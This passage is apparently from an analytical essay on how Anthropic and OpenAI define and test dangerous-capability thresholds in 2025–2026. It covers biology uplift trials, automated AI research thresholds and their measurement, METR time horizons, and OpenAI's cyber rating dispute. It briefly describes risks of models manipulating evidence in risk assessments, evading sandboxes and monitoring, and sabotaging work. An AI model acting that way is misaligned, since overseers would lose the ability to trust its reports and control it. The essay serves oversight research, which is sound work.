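| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

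The scores on the virology tasks reflect the best of five attempts. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one of them, but it scored far below the mark on the knowledge questions and slightly worse than its predecessor. Anthropic considered the manual grading of those questions unreliable. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, was no longer useful for comparing the models because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

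Both verdicts depended on judgment as well as the numbers. Sonnet 4's two virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme called for more evaluation, but Anthropic ruled the threshold out for the model, noting that it was below the rule-in mark. The weaker uplift and the specialists' findings support that decision, although the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model.

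### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. It added automated filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, protected the model against theft. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

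The company was similarly tentative in public. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that its chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists. Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could make a biological weapon with a language model's help, but they judged the decision largely justified because the tests could not rule this out either.

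OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its test for that level, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The two companies used different wordings and different baseline years (2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic). In doubtful cases, Anthropic had to justify lighter protection, while OpenAI left mixed evidence to its leaders' judgment. Both companies nevertheless strengthened safeguards when they could no longer rule the capability out, before they had evidence that the model met their description. That is a lower bar than the published wording, so outsiders can't infer from the stronger safeguards that a model has the dangerous ability.

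### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

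Models can reach a capability level much sooner than experts expect. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models had several new capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the team after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, existing models already did.

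This could mean that the risk had risen fivefold without anyone noticing, or that the respondents had treated the test as a sign of broader abilities they imagined would arrive with it. If those abilities were still missing, the higher estimate didn't apply. Ho and Berg made the same point about benchmarks generally, writing that a poor score suggests little added risk but that the meaning of a good one is "highly ambiguous".

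Anthropic could take precautions at this level because it could introduce ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. It doubted it could do the same at higher levels, where the safeguards it had outlined might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade them to act, but its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A developer can reasonably protect its own model because it might be dangerous, but will find it harder to persuade competitors to bear large costs for the same reason.

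### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The obvious way to resolve the ambiguity is to test people in a laboratory. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures, as *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes. It saw no uplift from Claude, but the participants who had only the internet also did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on experience might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

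*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI models, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, and the people who judged success didn't know which group a participant was in.

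The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any single task either. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and came closest to a significant advantage in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group.

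Because so few people finished, the main comparison rests on nine successes. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

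"No significant difference" here means that chance could explain the gap. It doesn't mean that the models gave no significant help in the sense of Anthropic's policy, which is about the size and consequences of the help.

Anthropic's multiples do concern size, and it derived them for a real-world trial, which is more like a laboratory study than a planning exercise. The whole pooled interval is below 2.8, so on that measure the mid-2025 models were within the acceptable range. But the top of the interval is close to the limit, and the study covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had 156 hours, while Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Ho and Berg noted that such studies can err in either direction. An equipped laboratory removes an obstacle that real attackers face, but volunteers may be less persistent than attackers.

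### What the result says about later models

A null result applies only to the models that participants used. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic complained that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a policy requires a company to show that a new model is safe, the company can't do so with a study of older models.

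The trial is still useful for judging later models, partly because it shows where 2025 models failed. They gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but were often wrong when participants needed exact sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Evaluators can check fairly quickly whether a new model still gets sequences and materials wrong. If it doesn't, the null result offers little reassurance about that model.

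The internet-only group's results will also stay useful for longer than the AI group's. A company that measures uplift against a world without recent AI could give a new model to a new group and compare the share who finish all the core tasks with the 6.6 percent who did so without AI. This would be weaker evidence than a new randomised trial, because the new participants might differ from the old ones, but it would take fewer people.

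The study also weakens the case for inferring practical help from test scores, because models that beat experts on written tests made little measurable difference to who finished the work. It is unknown how much of this gap remains in stronger models. Anthropic has continued to run shorter trials, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two of them.

Anthropic has since become more definite about the lower threshold. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it held its overall judgment on chemical and biological risk "with some uncertainty". By then, the higher threshold had become the harder one to judge.

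### A higher threshold with numbers in its footnotes

Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. The March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy described a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) changed the threshold to the ability to "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. It also required that the weapons have the potential to cause far more damage than COVID-19.

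Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

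Footnotes make this more exact. The small number of specialists might be "hundreds", and a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. "Otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19, which is a lower bar than in February.

The numbers specify who gets the help and what to compare it with, but not how much help counts. To address this, Anthropic replaced a word of degree with a comparison between the model and a human specialist, which is easier to test, at least in principle. Evaluators could give one team the model and another team a specialist, give both teams a harmless problem of similar difficulty, and have judges compare the results without knowing which team produced them. They would still have to decide how similar the results must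 be, and whether success on the harmless problem would carry over to a weapon.

The new wording also covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce expertise and excludes other ways of helping, as Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment. For example, a model might save years of work for a team that already has a specialist.

This difference may already have affected a decision. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the description in the February version, which Anthropic had replaced only weeks earlier. Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old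 threshold either, because that also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. But the change in wording made it easier to conclude that the model was below the threshold, even though Anthropic had relaxed the condition on damage.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The model comes in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. If the model had crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic's plan was to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. The verdict therefore affected how much the biology safeguards had to cover, but Anthropic would have needed them either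 way.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

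## Automated AI research: from "entry-level researcher" to a doubled rate of progress

In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its higher biology threshold twice and its threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) three times, in February, April and July. The R&D threshold addresses the worry that AI systems could take over improving AI, with each generation building the next one faster. Every other dangerous ability might then arrive before anyone had prepared for it.

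The wording matters because, since February 2026, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic has promised to delay such models in some circumstances. For example, it would delay one if it had a clear lead over its competitors and couldn't yet make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

### A junior colleague and a thousandfold year

Version 2.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, a written argument that it had acceptably reduced the risks from models with dangerous goals of their own. The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and required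 security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model.

The description left room for disagreement, even though most people can picture an entry-level researcher. "Remote-only" excluded work that must be done in the building. It was unclear whether "the work" meant the tasks such a person finishes in a week or the whole job, which includes learning a company's systems over months and noticing when a project has gone wrong. The job also changes as AI improves. If junior staff hand their coding to a model, their job becomes whatever the model can't do, so the model could fall short of the threshold no matter how much work it had taken over.

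Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the higher level, which a model would reach if one year's growth in effective compute, observed or projected, equalled two average years of growth between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at 35-fold a year by multiplying three factors: 4.2 for the computing power used in training, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two such years would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

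The first two factors came from research by Epoch AI, but Anthropic called the third an "informal estimate". The threshold would be about 550-fold if the third factor were actually 2, and about 2,200-fold if it were 4.

At first, Anthropic did not need to measure any of this. It had replaced its 2023 pass mark with a checkpoint based on two-to-eight-hour tasks, and it could rule out both levels for any model that fell below that checkpoint.

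### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the comparison to an entry-level researcher. Instead, a model crossed the threshold if Anthropic determined that it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had previously used this definition for the higher of its two levels. Anthropic also stopped promising an affirmative case, and instead recommended that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model crosses the threshold.

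The change ended any dispute about what a junior researcher does. But Anthropic had also removed the figures 35 and 1,000, so the policy no longer gave a unit for "progress". Readers noticed that the new phrase could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of the researchers who improve them. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement in "aggregate AI capabilities".

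Version 3.1 also set out two ways of crossing the threshold. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second way is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that AI capabilities are improving, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend could lead to still more acceleration.

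The factor of five rules out a model that can do all the work but only at a hundred times the price of the staff. "Fully substitute" is still a very strict condition, because a model fails it if only people can do even one kind of essential work. A company whose models did 95 percent of its research could truthfully say that they hadn't met the condition.

The definition of acceleration created a new difficulty, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced in 2026 if researchers had worked without AI tools. Version 3.0 had used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, and researchers can at least estimate how fast AI advanced in those years.

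In July, in version 3.4, Anthropic added a requirement that the rate of progress be double the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models, during a period when AI contributed little to the research. With a baseline this long, one unusually good or bad release has less effect. Continuing the trend must now seem "likely to lead to" greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it could.

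Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still hasn't specified how long a doubled rate must last, which measure of capability to use, or which past generations count as having had little help from AI.

### How doubling turns 9 into 81

Since version 3.1, Anthropic has used an example to explain a doubled rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use for training, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Compounding over two normal years gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so a doubled rate means 81-fold growth in one year. Reading "double" as 18-fold would set the threshold much too low, since 18-fold growth is only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

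If a normal year multiplies effective compute by *g*, a year at *r* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g*^*r*. The table applies this formula to the 9-fold baseline in Anthropic's example and to its 35-fold estimate from 2025.

| Rate of progress compared with normal | Growth in a year, 9-fold baseline | Growth in a year, 35-fold baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 35 |
| 1.41 (the square root of 2) | 22 | 153 |
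| 2 | 81 | 1,225 |
| 5 | 59,049 | about 53 million |

The row for 1.41 shows what might happen if AI doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic warns that doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power, so a team that designs twice as many experiments may have to wait for chips to run them. Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises with the square root of productivity. Doubled productivity would then make progress 1.41 times as fast and give a 22-fold year. An 81-fold year would require researchers to be four times as productive. The February 2026 wording was ambiguous, so one reader could have declared the threshold crossed at 22-fold and another at 81-fold.

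Nobody knows how researchers' output relates to the rate of AI progress, so figures on output are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The number of lines each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, and rose faster in 2026. These are large changes in how people work, but a count of lines doesn't show how much better the resulting models are.

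The table's two columns also show why "double" is a better threshold than any fixed multiple. A 1,000-fold gain in one year equals roughly two years of progress at the 35-fold baseline, but more than three at the 9-fold baseline. The 9-fold example leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which the 2025 estimate included.

### When AI only keeps the pace steady

Version 3.4 also settled a hard case. Suppose that effective compute grew 9-fold a year before AI contributed much to research. Chips then become scarce, which would cut growth to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Progress is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, since 9-fold growth equals two successive 3-fold increases, but no faster than before.

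Under version 3.1, this case met the numerical condition, though Anthropic could have argued about whether the trend might lead to further acceleration. Under version 3.4, growth would have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic says in its changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument for expecting the same pace to continue. A steady pace also leaves governments and safety researchers about as much time between model generations as they had before. Because Anthropic now compares progress with a rate it has observed, its verdict depends less on guesses about how fast progress would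 be without AI.

But some of the danger comes from AI doing the research, whatever the pace. Anthropic warns that at this threshold AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That could happen as easily in a 9-fold year as in an 81-fold one. Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold include complete logs of critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Those logs would be useful in the steady case too. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers part of this concern, but crossing it doesn't make a model "highly capable" or trigger the promises of delay.

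A steady pace can also hide a coming jump. In the example, the large effects of the chip shortage and the AI tools happen to cancel out. If the shortage ended, the tools that had doubled a 3-fold rate might double a 9-fold one, and growth could go from 9-fold to 81-fold with no sign of it in the earlier trend. To see this coming, a company would have to keep estimating AI's contribution, even though it is harder to measure than the overall pace.

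Anthropic's answer is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but an earlier threshold is still needed. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with lighter requirements. The entry-level researcher threshold, which it removed in February, was of that kind.

### Saturated tests and a survey of sixteen people

Anthropic still used the entry-level wording when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model's system card covered a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of real software problems), two suites of AI research tasks, and a survey of staff who used the model. One suite included writing kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips), training a language model, and building a new compiler. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold. But it added that confidently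 ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or exceeding high marks on the tests used to rule it out (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

Once models do well on a rule-out test, the test can no longer distinguish a model that programs very well from one that could replace a researcher. Anthropic therefore relied more on asking its own researchers.

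It had asked seven of them about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly earlier model. None believed the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. One estimated a productivity gain of about 100 percent, five gave figures between 15 and 40 percent, and one gave no figure. Four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code, the coding tool they used, rather than to improvements in the model.

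By the time of Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most autonomy tests had saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that none of the 16 believed it could.

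If those 16 people were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, about a sixth of all the researchers could still have disagreed with them. With seven people, as in the earlier survey, it could have been about a third. The sample size matters less than the fact that a survey measures what people believe about a model. These respondents knew the job and used the model, so their opinion is useful, but they also worked for a company that would face extra obligations if they said yes. GovAI reports Anthropic's own argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold that brought burdensome requirements.

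A survey also needs a rule for how many respondents must say that a model has the capability before it counts as crossing the threshold. For one of these surveys, Anthropic's rule was that a model stayed below the threshold if most respondents doubted that it could automate a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below threefold. Under that rule, the model could still have stayed below the threshold if 7 of the 16 respondents had said it could do the job. This is a poor way to rule out a capability, because if even a quarter of the people who know the job best think a model can do it, there is a substantial chance that they are right.

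In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

Besides using the survey, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it published on February 10, 2026. It had promised, when it released Opus 4.5, to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report supplied part of the affirmative case that the threshold would have required, so Anthropic again took a precaution without deciding that its model had the capability. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold.

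By the summer, Anthropic would probably have found it even harder to rule out that a model met the old threshold. In his commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz wrote that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to think it could fully replace junior employees within several months. Under the 2025 policy, that would have been a strong reason to prepare an affirmative case, but by August the ability to replace junior employees no longer triggered any requirement by itself.

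### Measuring progress with an index

Once the threshold was about the pace of progress, Anthropic needed a way to measure that pace. One of its measures is the AECI, a capability index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. The AECI is based on an index from Epoch AI but also uses Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. An index can stay useful longer than any single test because its makers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. If scores normally rise in a straight line over time, a doubled rate of progress would make the line twice as steep.

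The index supplemented other kinds of evidence. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview still included results from task-based tests and a staff survey, along with examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained "well below the capability level of our human engineers" in AI research. In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 included a section on the AECI trend, and Anthropic concluded that this model did not cross the threshold either.

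The August risk report covered models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Opus models were on the trend line, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Such a jump can imply a short period of very fast progress. If a model comes out two months after its predecessor and is four months ahead of the line, the company has made six months of progress in two, three times the normal rate. Only a jump that AI helped to cause counts toward the threshold, and Anthropic did not treat the Mythos jump as crossing it because it believed that AI had not caused the jump. Identifying the cause of a jump in the index is a matter of judgment.

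Anthropic introduced a test called CoBench for the other way of crossing the threshold, replacing the research staff. It measures how often a model finds the root cause of past technical problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic considers 85 percent to be the level of a model that could fully replace its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. An unreleased internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8 percent.

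These results are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 in June as the most capable model it had ever trained, yet it scored below Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. That removal should have lowered Mythos Preview's score. Model 2 was 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on the index, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for specialised work and gave it fewer general skills. If so, the index may be least reliable for models that a company keeps for its own research, which are the models that matter most here.

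The 85 percent cutoff also has a construct validity problem. Finding the cause of a known fault is only part of research. A scientist also has to choose which questions to pursue and recognise when a result is important, so a model could score above 85 percent and still be unable to replace the staff.

Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not crossed the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, it estimated that they were speeding up its work, but not enough to double the rate of progress. It was less confident in this than before, explaining that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted by Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

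Anthropic also described the doubling as a possible early warning. In the scenario that concerns it most, effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year, which is about 3 to 10 years of progress at the baseline rate of 9-fold a year. The threshold of two years of progress in one is not far below that range, and Anthropic may need several months of data to recognise a doubling.

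### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generation of improvement to one-fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks.

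Making the same progress in one-fifth of the time means five times the rate. With the 9-fold yearly baseline, that would be a 59,000-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI can justify a higher bar because reaching it has a heavier consequence, a halt to further development. But if OpenAI waited for the one-fifth figure, several years' worth of normal progress could happen before it acted. Its alternative condition, the superhuman research scientist, could be met earlier, but OpenAI gives no number for it.

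The "High" level is close to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected. It concerns how much help researchers get, so a model could reach it even if overall progress stayed steady. Evaluators could test it fairly directly by giving some researchers the model and others a human assistant, then comparing how much each group finished. The comparison with 2024 would become harder over time, as fewer researchers remembered how to work without AI.

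### Task length as a threshold

METR's "time horizon" is a different numeric measure that does not require estimating the pace of research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced it in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

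Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours used the same kind of unit, but without a success rate. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a horizon of about 40 hours, a full working week, as a provisional level for concern about automated AI research. It estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. The whole interval was far below 40 hours, so the uncertainty did not affect the conclusion.

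The uncertainty grew as models improved. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The whole interval is below 40 hours, but it covers the entire range of Anthropic's old checkpoint. For Opus 4.6, METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Because 40 hours is well inside that interval, the measurement could not establish whether the model had reached that level.

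METR warned that its tasks were nearly saturated. To find the upper end of a model's range, evaluators need tasks that the model usually fails, and METR had few that were long enough. METR can narrow the interval by adding tasks that take people several days, but it must then pay experts to do them, and the models may have improved again by the time the experts finish.

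## OpenAI's cyber threshold and a dispute over what its words require

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted that rating but argued that OpenAI lacked safeguards the rating required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Unlike the disagreements over Anthropic's research threshold, which were about whether a model had reached it, this dispute was about what the threshold required.

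### "High" and "Critical" for cyberattacks

The definitions come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published on April 15, 2025. OpenAI was still applying them in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

Under OpenAI's threshold, a model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems set up to resist attack, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

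A model can also reach "Critical" in either of two ways. It can find zero-days of every severity level and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. Or it can invent a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Neither definition contains a quantity, and both have borderline cases. A bank with its own security team is surely "reasonably hardened", but a dental practice with an up-to-date firewall may or may not be.

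A "High" rating brings three main duties. OpenAI must protect the model against theft, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company, and have safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". The February dispute was about the last duty.

### Three tests for three skills

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test.

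The test for discovering exploits is a set of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The model gets up to 12 tries at a challenge and needs to succeed only once. Scores on such challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" but below "High". GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

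To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. The model had to find and exploit each flaw from outside, without a description of it or access to the source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex 87 percent.

The end-to-end test, Cyber Range, puts the model in a simulated network where it must plan and carry out an attack with several steps. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight.

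Four of those 15 scenarios were new, and they made the test harder. Counting only the 11 older scenarios gives quite different percentages:

| Model | All 15 scenarios | The 11 older scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (60%) | 9 (82%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (53%) | 8 (73%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 (80%) | 10 (91%) |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed a 75 percent cutoff on the older list of scenarios and failed it on the longer one. OpenAI sensibly keeps adding scenarios to keep the test difficult, but each addition would have changed the meaning of a percentage written into the framework.

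OpenAI gives no cutoffs for the three tests in the text of the card. It says that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of "High" on operational consistency. If OpenAI based that judgment on CVE-Bench, the two models' ratings differed because of three percentage points, or about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The gap on Cyber Range was much larger and may have had more influence on the ratings.

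### Necessary but not sufficient

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI says that excelling on them is "necessary but not sufficient" for "High" capability. The tests can therefore rule out "High" capability but not establish it, and OpenAI calls their pass marks "canary thresholds".

It explains why passing is not enough. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along prepared paths and leave out much of a real campaign, such as phishing. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The Cyber Range networks have no active defenders and less clutter than real ones, so the right path is easier to find.

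The claim that passing is necessary has less support. It rests on past attacks, which people planned and carried out. An attacker with a cheap model might do severe harm through thousands of unreliable attempts, without the consistency that earlier attackers needed. A model could also fail a test because testers elicited its abilities poorly, and OpenAI would then wrongly clear it.

Evidence from outside OpenAI was mixed. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks and 53 percent of attempts to evade detection, but solved none of the scenarios in a separate set of long, multi-stage ones.

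OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was "High" but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, as it had done for biology in 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), though OpenAI's duties were the same either way.

### A duty in one column and a condition in the next

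OpenAI released the model on February 5. Five days later, Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of deploying it without the misalignment safeguards that "High" cyber capability required. The group argued that this broke SB 53, a California law that, among other things, prohibits developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks.

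OpenAI sets out its thresholds in a table with columns for each level's capability, risk, and safeguards. For "High" cyber capability, the safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The risk column describes two dangers. The first is that attackers could automate and multiply their attacks. The second is that models could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, and its description begins with the disputed phrase, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

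OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it.

The Midas Project interprets the wording to mean that a "High" cyber rating is enough to trigger the duty, while OpenAI says the model must also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI had already given its view in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

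OpenAI's reading fits the table's layout. The safeguards in the last column are labeled "risk-specific", and the misalignment safeguards clearly address the second danger, which OpenAI describes only for autonomous models. The "High" entry for biology doesn't list that danger, and it doesn't require misalignment safeguards either.

But other parts of the framework favour the Midas Project's reading. The framework requires misuse safeguards for "external deployment" and misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could have added autonomy as a condition in the same place. An appendix also lists ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including using evaluations of long-range autonomy to show that the model cannot act autonomously. If OpenAI can meet the duty by proving a lack of autonomy, it would be odd for that same lack to exempt it from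 the duty.

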